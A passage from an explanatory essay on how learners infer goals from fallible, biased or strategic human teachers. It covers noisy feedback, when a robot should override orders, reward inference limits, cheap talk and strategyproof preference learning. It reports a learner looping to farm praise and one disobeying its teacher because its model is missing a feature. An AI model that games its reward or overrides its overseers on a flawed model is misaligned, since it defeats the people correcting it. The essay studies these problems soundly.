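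Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014), in *Programming by Feedback*, acknowledge that their learner can't tell competence from consistency either. It shows the teacher one attempt at a time and asks whether it is better than the best attempt so far. They assume that the teacher always answers correctly if the difference in value, z, is larger than some threshold δ. For smaller differences, the chance that the teacher prefers the new attempt is

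(δ + z) / 2δ

If δ = 1 and the new attempt is better by 0.5, the teacher recognises this 75% of the time. If the two attempts are equally good, the teacher picks at random.

The learner doesn't know δ, only that it lies between 0 and some maximum M. Akrour and colleagues let δ vary from answer to answer, because if it were fixed for each teacher, one unusually large mistake could permanently rule out the true reward function. This makes the learner more cautious and possibly slower, but the learner can recover from a large mistake and still works if the teacher changes their mind or another teacher takes over.

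One experiment in a simulated grid with 25 cells varied both the teacher's actual competence and the learner's estimate of it. Actual competence affected the result most. But underestimating the teacher also led it to make more mistakes, so the learner's estimate can be partly self-fulfilling. A learner that distrusts its teacher learns slowly, so it keeps showing poor attempts that are hard to tell apart, and the teacher misjudges them more often. If it trusted a competent teacher, it would soon produce attempts that are easier to compare.

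With this method, the learner needed about 30 answers to solve the grid task and 15 to keep a simulated bicycle upright. It needed only two to balance a pole on a cart, however unreliable the teacher was. A small humanoid robot needed 10 answers to learn a simple pose when the task had 13 states, and 24 answers when the task had 20 states.

Advice can also carry a stated degree of uncertainty. *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025) set this uncertainty between 0 and 0.8 and measured the learner's total reward. A program advised on every situation or on 20% of them, and a person advised on about 10% or 5%. Without advice, the learner earned a total reward of 698.

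| Uncertainty | Program, all situations | Program, a fifth | Person, 10% | Person, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,900 | 9,915 | 9,768 | 8,051 |
| 0.4 | 7,974 | 5,216 | 6,121 | 2,135 |
| 0.8 | 1,503 | 524 | 1,126 | 1,109 |

When the advice was certain, advice on a tenth of the situations was almost as good as advice on all of them. As uncertainty increased, the amount of advice mattered more. In one case, with advice on a fifth of the situations and an uncertainty of 0.8, the learner did worse than with no advice. Since the researchers chose the uncertainty levels, the experiment doesn't show whether people can judge how uncertain they should be.

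Even advice that sounds harmless can be worse than none. *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the rule "whenever you are on a ladder, go up" made learning significantly worse in a simple game without threats. The learner could do well in that game on its own, so advice could help only a little, and imperfect advice could do harm. In a block-stacking task, by contrast, a learner that asked for advice when it was uncertain consistently earned more reward than one without advice.

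### When to follow advice that seems mistaken

In the example with the less reliable neighbour, the farmer still thinks there is a 73% chance that spraying doesn't pay. The farmer should spray anyway, because spraying gains 15 if the neighbour is right and loses only 5 if the neighbour is wrong. A learner can therefore have good reason to follow advice it believes is probably mistaken.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied when a learner should override its teacher. A self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in snow, they argue, but not let a child switch it to manual by accident. In their model, the teacher gives an order in each round and the learner decides whether to follow it. Both want the same reward, but only the teacher knows what it is, and the teacher sometimes gives the wrong order. The advantage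 of overriding is

Δ = average of [R(the learner's action) − R(the ordered action)]

A learner that always obeys has Δ = 0. Milli and colleagues proved that Δ is never negative for a learner that has a correct model of its teacher, uses all the orders so far to estimate the reward, and then chooses the best action. Always obeying is optimal only if the teacher never makes mistakes. As the learner collects more orders, it eventually obeys only the right ones. Δ is larger in the long run with a worse teacher, but it takes longer to grow because that teacher's orders reveal less about the reward.

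This argument fails if the learner's model omits something that matters. Suppose local concern is high and the neighbour tells the farmer not to use pesticide. In the barley network, pesticide then causes bad publicity half the time, which lowers the reward by 0.5 × 20 = 10 on average, while a high yield adds only 5, so the neighbour is right. But a farmer who has never heard of bad publicity sees only the higher yield, dismisses the order as a mistake and uses the pesticide. If the neighbour keeps repeating the order, the farmer may instead conclude that the neighbour dislikes high yields.

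Milli and colleagues found the same problem in simulations with ten actions and ten relevant features. When the learner lacked some of the features, it disobeyed too often, and Δ could become negative, meaning it would have done better to obey every order. When it had irrelevant features as well as the relevant ones, it obeyed more than necessary but still did better than one that always obeyed. They conclude that having too many features is much safer than having too few. The barley learner would learn more slowly with an irrelevant variable, but it could overrule a teacher who is right if it lacked a relevant one.

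How the learner estimates the reward also affects how obedient it is. One simple learner uses no prior beliefs about the reward and picks the reward function that makes the orders so far most probable. It follows the first order whenever some reward function would make that order the best choice. Having the wrong value of λ doesn't change its actions, because λ only rescales its estimate of the reward. A learner that uses prior beliefs does better if its model is correct, but with the wrong λ it gives the teacher's orders too much or too little weight relative to those beliefs.

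Milli and colleagues used this property to detect missing features. Their learner obeys its first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether it would have chosen the same action if it had received only that order. If it would often have chosen differently, no reward function in its model explains those orders. The model is then probably missing a feature, so the learner continues to obey. In the simulations, this learner did better than the simple one when features were missing and just as well when none were.

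A very careless teacher might also give orders that no reward function explains, particularly if the model has few features. The test would then make the learner obey a teacher it has good reason to doubt. Milli and colleagues recommend that learners lean towards obedience for now, because any model of what people want is probably incomplete.

### What the barley learner would need

To tolerate honest mistakes, the barley learner would have to treat the teacher's statements as probable instead of certain. It initially gives each possible arrow in its diagram a probability of 0.1. If a teacher says that an arrow exists, and is right 90% of the time whether or not it does, the probability should rise to 0.5. With a teacher who is right 60% of the time, it should rise to 0.14. Later harvests could raise or lower the probability, and the learner could eventually drop the arrow. But the learner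 would have to keep track of more possible diagrams, which is the computational problem that Appelgren and Lascarides encountered with towers.

The learner would also need a model of the teacher's errors to interpret a contradiction. Suppose the farmer thinks there is a 50% chance that a hidden variable reverses the best action in half of all seasons. If there is such a variable, two remarks about which action was better will conflict half the time. If there isn't, they conflict only when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens 18% of the time with a teacher who is right 90% of the time, and 48% of the time with one who is right 60% of the time. After a conflict, the probability of a hidden variable is therefore 74% with the first teacher, which makes the conflict worth a question, but only 51% with the second, which is almost no change.

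The farmer would then have to wait for more evidence. Over ten seasons with no hidden variable, the more reliable teacher would favour the same action about nine times, and the less reliable one about six times. With a hidden variable, both would favour each action about five times. The farmer could easily tell nine from five, but telling six from five could take a hundred seasons or more. The farmer could ask several neighbours instead of waiting, as long as they don't all make the same mistake.

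## What if the teacher errs consistently or has no settled goal?

Asking several neighbours doesn't help the farmer if they all believe the same wrong rule. Suppose each neighbour estimates how much spraying is worth. Their estimates scatter with a standard deviation of σ, around an average that is too high by b. After n independent estimates, the typical error of the farmer's average is

√(b² + σ²/n)

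With σ = 10 and b = 6, the error shrinks at first and then stops shrinking:

| Estimates | Typical error | Error the farmer expects if it assumes no bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.7 | 10 |
| 25 | 6.3 | 2 |
| 100 | 6.1 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 6.0 | 0.1 |

More advice removes only the scatter, and after 100 estimates the farmer would consider an error of 6 practically impossible.

The noisy-choice model allows only for random errors. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A learner that expects only random errors can't tell whether the student underestimated the work or wanted to finish even later. If it assumes the wrong bias, such as a weakness for immediate pleasure, it might conclude that the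 student enjoys writing all night and delete the paper so that they can write it again.

### How people actually teach

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, had 18 people train a simulated robot to bake a cake. Participants could send the robot a reward between −1 and 1 at any time, and could attach it to an object by clicking on it. The instructions described these rewards as feedback, and the learning algorithm treated them that way. All but one participant succeeded in teaching the task, but they used the rewards in ways the algorithm didn't expect:

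- Fifteen of the 18 rewarded an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf. This could only mean "use this next".
- On average, 69.8% of rewards were positive. Most people already favoured positive rewards in the first quarter of training, before the robot behaved well.
- People gave more rewards per action as training went on, although this kind of algorithm benefits most from early rewards.

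If the teacher rewards the bowl as guidance just after the robot has put down the flour, the algorithm treats the reward as evidence that putting down the flour was good. Every teacher who uses rewards this way will cause this kind of error, so adding more of them won't cancel it out.

Generous praise causes a different problem when a learner tries to maximize it. Cederborg (2017), in *Artificial learners adopting normative conventions from human teachers*, describes experiments in which a learner moved to a bad location and then took several good steps back to its starting point. Teachers tended to give more praise for the return than criticism for the mistake. If the mistake earns −2 and each of three steps back earns 1, every loop earns a net 1, so the learner gets the most reward by repeating the loop forever.

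MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether people rate an action on its own merits. Online participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain cells, and rated each step from −50 to 50. For the first two rounds, the dog's behaviour was bad, alright or good, depending on the group. In the third round, every dog took the same "alright" route, which avoided the forbidden cells but wasn't the shortest. The participants rated its first step very differently:

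| Behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

A learner that took these ratings as measurements of the step's value would reach opposite conclusions from different groups. MacGlashan and colleagues propose that a rating instead measures how much better an action is than the learner's current behaviour:

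A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the total reward the learner can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then behaves as usual, and V(s) is the total it can expect if it behaves as usual from the start. Suppose the bad, alright and good routes are worth 0, 6 and 10. The formula then gives the alright route a rating of 6 after bad behaviour, 0 after alright behaviour and −4 after good behaviour. People did praise the dog in the first case and criticise it in the last, as the formula predicts. But they also criticised it when it repeated its alright behaviour, perhaps because they expected it to improve.

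MacGlashan and colleagues built a learning method, COACH, around this formula. It uses a rating to make the recent action more or less likely, without treating the rating as a reward to collect. When a teacher stops praising something the learner now does reliably, COACH doesn't unlearn it. COACH also allows for reaction time by shifting each rating back a fixed number of decisions. People respond 0.2 to 0.8 seconds late, and the robot in the study made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so a rating refers to an action roughly 6 to 24 decisions earlier. A learner can correct for a consistent error like this delay once somebody has identified it.

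More recently, Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two answers from language models and then explain their choice. In four trials per person, the explanation page secretly showed the answer they had rejected and described it as the one they had selected. People detected only 9% of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 detected none. One participant chose an accurate answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star, then, after the swap, praised the other answer as specific and accurate, although it contained factual errors.

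The swaps came after the choices, so they don't show that the choices were wrong. Some people may have noticed a swap without reporting it. But the results suggest that many of these preferences were weak, and that a learner can't rely on people's explanations to check them. Weak preferences matter because errors in close comparisons are the most harmful. When Wu reversed 30% of the comparisons in a training set, the smaller of two reward models changed its ranking in 40% of cases if the closest pairs were reversed, and in 23% if the clearest pairs were.

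*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* provides evidence that inconsistent answers don't cancel out when averaged. Removing the least consistent people from existing datasets reversed the majority's judgment of harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. If their ratings had only varied randomly around the same average as everyone else's, removing them would have changed the averages much less. The remaining ratings aren't necessarily closer to the truth, since less consistent people may also hold different values.

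### Why behaviour alone does not reveal the goal

A learner might try to infer the teacher's biases and goal together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour can't separate the two, even if the learner knows exactly what the teacher would do in every situation. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which is whatever turns that reward function into a policy π:

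p(R) = π

The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects them. Suppose a teacher always pushes the coffee robot away from the laptop. At least three explanations fit:

| How the teacher chooses | Reward for protecting the laptop | What the teacher does | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the best option | 2 | Pushes | Take the detour |
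| Always picks the worst option | −2 | Pushes | Cross the laptop |
| Pushes whatever the reward is | 0 | Pushes | Either |

The explanations also predict the same future pushes, so watching the teacher for longer doesn't help. Ambiguity about the scale of a reward is harmless by comparison, because this ambiguity could lead the robot to do exactly the opposite of what the teacher wants. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy the learner follows, some reward function would make its loss at least half the greatest loss possible for any policy and any reward function.

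Scientists' usual preference for the simplest explanation does little to rule out a teacher who always picks the worst option. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By this measure, reversing both the planner and the reward function adds little more than two minus signs, so the reversed explanation is almost exactly as simple as the original.

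Some absurd explanations of the teacher's behaviour are probably simpler than the true one. A few extra lines can turn any program that reproduces the behaviour into a planner that ignores rewards, or into a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the teacher does and 0 for everything else. Under that reward function, every mistake is intentional, so a neighbour who forgot the fungicide must have wanted to forget it. Even if the shortest description of the behaviour uses the teacher's true goal, the absurd explanations can include that description.

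The true explanation also has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a correct account of human bias would have to include this difference. If such details make the true explanation 100 bits longer than an absurd one, a learner that halves an explanation's prior probability for every extra bit would give the true one a probability 2¹⁰⁰ times lower. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd explanations are close to the simplest possible, but argue only informally that the true one is more complex.

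The learner therefore needs what they call a normative assumption, which is a belief it can't derive from behaviour about which goals are plausible or what counts as a mistake. In their example, Alice has a strong poker hand and matches Bob's bet. She may want to win money, and match the bet because the odds favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and match it because his confidence suggests that he has the better hand. We could watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards, but we would interpret that behaviour using assumptions we already hold about people.

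Asking Alice doesn't avoid the problem, because her answer is also behaviour, and someone who always picked the worst option would give a misleading answer. A teacher's sincerity and competence are normative assumptions in this sense. The barley learner also observes numerical rewards, so it depends on these assumptions less than the coffee robot does.

### How wrong can the learner's model of the teacher be?

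Shah and colleagues tested two assumptions that could make the problem solvable. One is that the learner knows the teacher's goal in some tasks, so it can learn the teacher's biases there and allow for them in other tasks. The other is that the teacher is close to rational. Both approaches also require the teacher to have the same biases in every task.

They created 12 simulated teachers that moved around small grids. Some planned only a few steps ahead, some were overconfident about where a move would take them, and some gave in to nearby temptations they had failed to anticipate. Half of them also chose with random noise. A neural network learned how each teacher planned from 7,000 examples with known rewards, and then inferred the rewards in 1,000 new examples. The table shows how much of the maximum reward a learner could earn with the inferred rewards:

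| Teacher | Network assumes a perfect teacher | Network assumes random noise only | Network learns the biases | Exact planner, assumes a perfect teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 87.3% | 73.9% | 86.9% | 98.1% |
| Overconfident | 87.5% | 70.7% | 82.1% | 97.5% |
| Random noise only | 8.5% | 90.7% | 91.4% | 8.7% |
| Noisy, gives in to temptation | 52.8% | 77.3% | 98.5% | 47.7% |
| Average of all 12 | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 71.9% |

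Learning the teachers' biases worked best on average. But a neural network only approximates planning, and this approximation lost a lot of reward. For teachers without random noise, an exact planner that ignored their biases did better than a network that had learned them.

Without known rewards, a network that started from the assumption of a rational teacher still reached about 85%. When Shah and colleagues removed that assumption, the average fell to between −4% and 3%, as we would expect from the impossibility argument. Known rewards are also hard to supply, since somebody has to specify the correct goal for thousands of tasks. All the teachers were simulated, and real people may have different biases in different tasks.

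A learner might not need a perfect model of its teacher. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which errors in the model are harmless when the learner has unlimited data. If the learner assumes a perfectly rational teacher, no errors are harmless. If it uses the noisy-choice model, the teacher's mistakes can follow almost any pattern, and the learner still finds the best policy as long as the teacher chooses the best action more often than any other. But a neighbour who blames fungus for every poor crop recommends fungicide after most droughts, so the guarantee doesn't apply because the neighbour's most common choice is the wrong one.

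A wrong value of the rationality coefficient λ is also harmless with unlimited data, although λ strongly affected what the coffee robot learned from a single push.

A wrong discount factor is much more dangerous. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that even a tiny error in γ can lead to a very different reward function. Suppose the learner assumes that γ = 0.9, and one possible reward function adds 900 for entering a certain field and subtracts 1,000 for leaving it one step later. Discounted by 0.9, the 1,000 counts as 900, so the two cancel out. The learner can't rule this reward function out, because it predicts the same behaviour as one without the extra amounts. But if the correct value is 0.91, the 1,000 counts as 910, and every visit to the field loses 10, which could easily outweigh everything the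 teacher cares about.

A teacher who looks less far ahead than the learner assumes causes this kind of error, and estimates of how people discount the future vary widely. But the theorem describes the worst case. A learner restricted to plausible reward functions might never consider one with such large, cancelling amounts, though it would have to be sure that the restriction didn't exclude the true one.

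Skalse and Abate also proved that teachers with almost identical behaviour can have opposite goals. With λ = 1, a teacher pushes 50.025% of the time if they gain 0.001 from a push, and 49.975% of the time if they lose 0.001. The learner could easily confuse these two teachers, but in this example the teacher would lose almost nothing from the mistake.

A bias that the learner understands can even be useful. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person can reach either of two rewards only by risking a fall into a hole. A rational person walks away no matter which reward is larger, so the learner can't tell which one they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals their preference.

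### Does the teacher have a complete goal to convey?

All these methods assume that the teacher has a reward function, even if the teacher expresses it badly. But people may have clear preferences only in situations they know well. A farm owner who has often traded yield against protein can say how much of one is worth giving up for the other. The same owner may never have compared yield with the village's goodwill, and may have no settled trade-off between them for the learner to find.

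This affects how the learner should ask questions. Suppose the owner says they want money and, when asked, confirms it. A learner that assumes the owner knows their complete reward function has no reason to ask anything else and starts maximising money. A learner that expects partial preferences would ask about cases where money is separated from what usually comes with it. For example, it might ask whether the owner would still want the money if there were nothing to buy and everybody despised them.

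When the owner answers such a question, they may be discovering what they wanted all along. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes a model in which people's preferences change only because they learn about their own desires. In that model, the true preferences exist from the start, so they can still serve as the learner's target. The learner could even try to infer what people would want if they thought harder.

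*Constructive Alignment* (2026) takes the opposing view that people construct preferences through interaction, so a learner's questions help to create the preferences it is trying to satisfy. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* also calls the discovery model only a partial solution, because some changes in preference don't make a person better informed or more rational.

Psychological research gives some support to each view. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* cites experiments in which people choose differently when told of a "90% survival rate" instead of a "10% mortality rate", and others in which they choose one option but rate the other higher. Yet other preferences stay the same over time and across wordings, and predict what people do. The owner's preference between yield and protein might pass such tests, but their first answer about the village might not.

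Asking the owner about the same new factors in a different order would help show whether the owner is discovering a settled goal or forming one while answering. If the goal is settled, the answers should eventually lead to the same reward function. If the order keeps changing the result, the questions are helping to create the goal. The barley learner can't run this test because it permanently accepts the first answer about what matters.

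A learner can also misread unstable answers as a moderate preference. If someone chooses A over B 75% of the time, the noisy-choice model with λ = 1 assigns A a reward log(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1, higher than B's. This is reasonable if the person weighs different legitimate considerations on different occasions. If they picked whichever option came first, and A came first 75% of the time, the difference of 1.1 reflects only the order of the options.

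Cederborg and Oudeyer (2014), in *A social learning formalism for learners*, propose that a learner should treat any reward function as an approximation to what the teacher wants, instead of something to maximise. They judge an action by what the teacher would think of it after learning everything the teacher considers relevant. For example, a teacher may be delighted with a clean apartment but would object on learning that the noise of cleaning it had disturbed the neighbours. Cederborg adds the example of a teacher who eats candy in front of the television. A learner that assumes the teacher wants every result of this behaviour might look for more efficient ways to damage teeth.

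In this approach, the learner also keeps several hypotheses about what the teacher's signals mean. A teacher who presses a "good" button might be comparing the latest action with the best possible one, or with the learner's last few attempts. If the learner keeps repeating the same improved action, its ratings should stay constant in the first case and decline in the second. The learner can test the hypotheses on a simple task it has already learned reliably from demonstrations or speech, then use the better one for harder tasks. Like Shah and colleagues' network, this approach needs some tasks where the right answer is already known.

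Cederborg and Oudeyer concede that nobody can quantify the learner's success when the teacher is a real person in an unstructured environment. Their standard also fits the discovery view better. If the owner's preferences would depend on whether they learned about the village or the harvest figures first, there may be several fully informed versions of the owner who want different things.

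## What if the teacher is not sincere?

A strategic teacher adapts the advice to how the learner will interpret it, whereas a neighbour who mistakes drought for fungus makes the same mistake whether or not the farmer believes him. If the neighbour sells fungicide and overstates the right dose by 2 litres, the farmer could notice and subtract 2 litres. But a seller who expects the subtraction will overstate the dose by 4 litres.

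A strategic teacher can also exploit a learner that judges reliability by past accuracy, a method that suits an honest but fallible teacher. Suppose the seller has been right about 19 of 20 small matters and now gives advice that the farmer would gain 10 by following if it is true, and lose 100 if it is false. A farmer who assumes the seller is 95% reliable follows the advice, because the expected gain is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. But the seller may have told the truth 19 times in order to be believed now.

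### Misleading someone with the truth

The seller can keep the barley learner spraying every year without lying. The learner discovers that temperature matters only after two corrections conflict, so the seller can truthfully correct it after unsprayed hot seasons and say nothing after sprayed cool ones.

Selecting evidence works the same way. Suppose the seller tested fungicide on ten fields and it helped on four. If the farmer starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure and then sees all ten results, the farmer would estimate a success rate of 5/12, or 42%. If the seller shows only the four successes, the estimate is 5/6, or 83%.

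A farmer who knows that there were ten fields can infer that the six missing results were failures, because the seller would have shown any other success. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces models of this kind, in which a speaker can withhold information but not lie, to work by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981. This inference works only if the farmer knows what the seller could have shown. If the farmer doesn't know how many fields there were, a seller with four successes in ten looks the same as one with four in four. Similarly, a farmer who has never thought about temperature won't notice that the results leave it out.

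### What a biased teacher can credibly say

At the other extreme, the speaker can say anything at no cost and the listener can't check it. Economists call this cheap talk. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much information still reaches the listener when the speaker's interests differ somewhat from the listener's.

Suppose θ is the best dose of fungicide this season, as a fraction of the maximum, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Only the neighbour knows θ. The neighbour sends a message, and the farmer then chooses a dose a. Their losses are

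farmer: (a − θ)²

neighbour: (a − θ − b)²

The bias b, which both of them know, is how much more fungicide the neighbour wants the farmer to use.

The neighbour can't credibly report exact doses, because if the farmer believed the reports, the neighbour would add b to each one. Crawford and Sobel showed that in equilibrium the neighbour reveals only which of several intervals θ lies in, as if choosing between words such as "low" and "high". Vague words are more credible than exact figures because switching to the next word up raises the farmer's dose by a lot, often by more than the neighbour wants.

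Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, of a course at MIT, derives the intervals for this example. On hearing an interval, the farmer chooses its midpoint. At the boundary between two intervals, the neighbour must be indifferent between the two words, so the neighbour's preferred dose must lie halfway between the two midpoints. If the boundaries are θ₀ = 0, θ₁, θ₂ and so on, this means that

θₙ₊₁ − θₙ = (θₙ − θₙ₋₁) + 4b

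Each interval is therefore 4b longer than the one below it. If the first has length x, the lengths of N intervals add up to

N · x + 2N(N − 1)b = 1

Since x must be positive, N intervals are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. With b = 1/20, this expression is 0.6 for three intervals and 1.2 for four, so the neighbour can use at most three words. The first interval has length 0.4/3, or 2/15, and the boundaries are at 2/15 and 7/15:

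| The neighbour says | Best dose for the farmer | The farmer uses |
|---|---|---|
| "Low" | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| "Medium" | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| "High" | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

The farmer's typical error (the root mean square) is 0.13 with advice and 0.29 without it. "High" is the vaguest word because a seller is most tempted to use it. This equilibrium is the most informative one. There is always another in which the farmer ignores everything the neighbour says, so the neighbour has no reason to say anything useful.

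The farmer can't recover the lost detail by trusting the neighbour more, because if the farmer believed exact figures, a neighbour who knew that the best dose was 0.30 would say 0.35. Both would be better off if the neighbour could credibly promise to report θ exactly, but the farmer has no reason to believe such a promise.

The farmer might still benefit from *following* exact figures that it doesn't believe. It would then use at most 0.05 too much, which is better than a typical error of 0.13. But it must never subtract the 0.05, or the neighbour will start adding more. As Wolitzky points out, a listener who can commit to such a rule, for example by delegating the decision, can achieve outcomes that cheap talk can't. The farmer also has to be sure the bias is small. With b = 0.5, the neighbour's words carry no information, and following them would give twice the average squared loss of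 ignoring them.

A teacher who is biased on one question may have no reason to mislead on another. In an example that Wolitzky takes from Chakraborty and Harbaugh, a seller has two products and wants the customer to buy one of them, no matter which. The customer's value for each product, and for buying nothing, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The seller can credibly say which product is better. This raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 and benefits the customer. The farmer could therefore ask the neighbour which fungicide is better and look elsewhere for advice on whether to spray. This stops working if one fungicide earns the neighbour a larger commission.

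### What the teacher said and what the teacher believes

Cheap-talk models usually treat a message as a signal with no fixed meaning, but a teacher who speaks a language can be held to what they say. In *Strategic conversation*, Asher and Lascarides (2013) study what a listener may conclude when the speaker's interests conflict with the listener's.

The main example is a trial in which a prosecutor asked a Mr Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied, "The company had an account there for about six months, in Zurich." This was true, but it suggested that he had never had one himself, which was false. He was convicted of perjury, but the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the prosecutor should have asked a follow-up question.

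Grice's maxims can't easily explain why people understood the reply as a "no". The prosecutor thought Bronston was hiding an account, so he had no reason to assume Bronston was trying to inform him. Asher and Lascarides argue that people interpret a reply by how it fits the question, even when they distrust the speaker. *Indirect answers and cooperation*, a commentary on one of their earlier papers, argues that this kind of linguistic cooperation is essential even when the speakers' other interests conflict.

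Asher and Lascarides separate two judgements about a reply:

- Safety: has the speaker publicly committed to this claim, in a way they can't plausibly deny later?
- Credibility: should the listener believe it?

If Bronston had said "Only my company had an account", a listener could safely have taken that as a "no", because "only" rules out the other people under discussion, including him. That answer would still have been false. His actual reply allowed him to say that he had never denied having an account.

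They test safety by asking what else the speaker could have said. In their model, the prosecutor gains 2 by recording an answer that Bronston meant to commit to, loses 2 by recording one from a Bronston who was only misdirecting him, and gets 0 by recording nothing. If p is the probability of misdirection, recording the answer is worth

2(1 − p) − 2p = 2 − 4p

Suppose p is 0.3, so that recording the answer is worth 0.8. The prosecutor then considers that Bronston could have said "no". A witness who wanted to misdirect would avoid saying it, while a sincere witness might say it 80% of the time. Since Bronston did not say it, p rises to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.68. Recording the answer is now worth −0.73, so the prosecutor should ask again.

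The barley learner doesn't distinguish between what the teacher said, what they committed to, what they probably believe and what is true. With a strategic teacher, it would have to record these separately. It could then ask the seller, "Does spraying pay in cool seasons?" The seller would have to say no, lie or visibly avoid the question. But a farmer who has never thought about temperature could only ask something more general, such as whether spraying is ever a waste of money.

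### Teachers who want different things

Teachers may also compete to influence the learner. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models, people compare outputs, and the learner infers a reward function from their choices. If the people disagree, the learner has to combine their preferences, and each person may try to shift the result toward their own.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example with two teachers and two options. We can think of the options as plans for the farm. The first teacher cares only about yield and the second only about the village's goodwill. The learner chooses the plan with the higher total value to both:

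| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Goodwill | 0.50 | 0 |
| Total if both teachers are honest | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Total if the first teacher claims to dislike goodwill | 0.50 | 0.75 |

If both teachers are honest, the learner chooses plan A and the first teacher gets 0.50. If the first teacher instead answers as though goodwill were as bad as yield is good, the learner chooses plan B, which gives the first teacher 0.75 and the second teacher nothing.

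Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, with one existing method, a single strategic teacher can make the result almost worthless to everyone else, however many honest teachers there are. In their proof, the teacher pretends to care a great deal about a feature that nobody values, because the option with the most of that feature also contains a little of something the teacher does want.

Ordinary methods for learning from comparisons can be manipulated in a similar way. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) explains that these methods implicitly combine people's preferences as a Borda count does, a voting rule that gives an option points for every alternative ranked below it. Under this rule, people can help their favourite by ranking its strongest rival below options they like even less.

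A method is strategyproof if no teacher can gain by misreporting their preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, with k teachers, such a method may achieve only 1/k of the best possible total value, even with unlimited data. The proof uses a theorem about voting. When there are three or more options, a strategyproof rule must either always follow the same voter or only ever choose between the same two options, though a rule that uses chance can mix these two kinds of rule. Suppose there are ten teachers and the rule always follows the first. One option is worth 1 to the first teacher and nothing to the others, while another is worth almost 1 to all ten. The rule chooses the first option and achieves about a tenth of the possible value.

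This is a worst case, and Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid it by restricting the problem. Their method estimates each teacher's feature weights, takes the median weight for each feature, and chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable medians that fit the data. Using medians limits how much a teacher can gain by exaggerating. If three teachers weight a feature at 1, 2 and 6, the median is 2, and it stays at 2 if the third teacher claims 600 instead, whereas the average would rise from 3 to 201.

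The method relies on the strong assumption that the learner can choose the amount of each feature independently of the others. The farm plans violate it, because the only way to get more yield is to give up all the goodwill. Even when the assumption holds, a teacher may gain a little by misreporting, because the learner only has estimates of the weights. If each teacher makes n comparisons and there are d features, the bound on this gain is proportional to √(d/n), provided the comparisons cover all the policies the learner might choose.

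The bound on the total value lost, ignoring constants and slowly growing factors, is

√(d/k) + k · √(d/n)

Adding teachers reduces the first term but increases the second. If the number of teachers doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second term the same. The first term also relies on the median being close to the average in a large group, which fails if a minority cares intensely. If three teachers give goodwill weights of −1, −1 and 10, the average is positive but the median is negative, so the learner would avoid goodwill.

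### Why independent sources help

A learner can sometimes find the truth without knowing who is lying, if enough sources report on the same thing. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies a learner whose observed rewards may differ from the true ones, for example because a sensor is faulty or somebody has deceived its supervisor.

They first prove that the learner can't succeed without some assumption about the corruption. If the true rewards lie between 0 and 1, we can replace each reward r with 1 − r and adjust the corruption to match, and the learner will observe the same thing. So whatever the learner does, its worst-case loss is at least half of the greatest loss possible. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about irrational teachers led to a bound of the same form.

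It helps to assume that at most q sources are corrupt, but only if the sources overlap. Suppose two villages each had either a good harvest (1) or a bad one (0), and at most one village gives false reports:

| What each village reports on | Reports | What may be true (first village, second village) |
|---|---|---|
| Only its own harvest | The first says 0, the second says 1 | (0, 1), (0, 0) or (1, 1) |
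| Both harvests | Both say (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

In the second case, at least one of the villages is honest and they agree, so the report must be true. In general, Everitt and colleagues prove that the learner can find the true rewards if each reward is visible either from a source known to be safe or from more than 2q sources, where q is the number of corrupt sources. With two corrupt sources, for example, five are enough, because the three honest ones are a majority.

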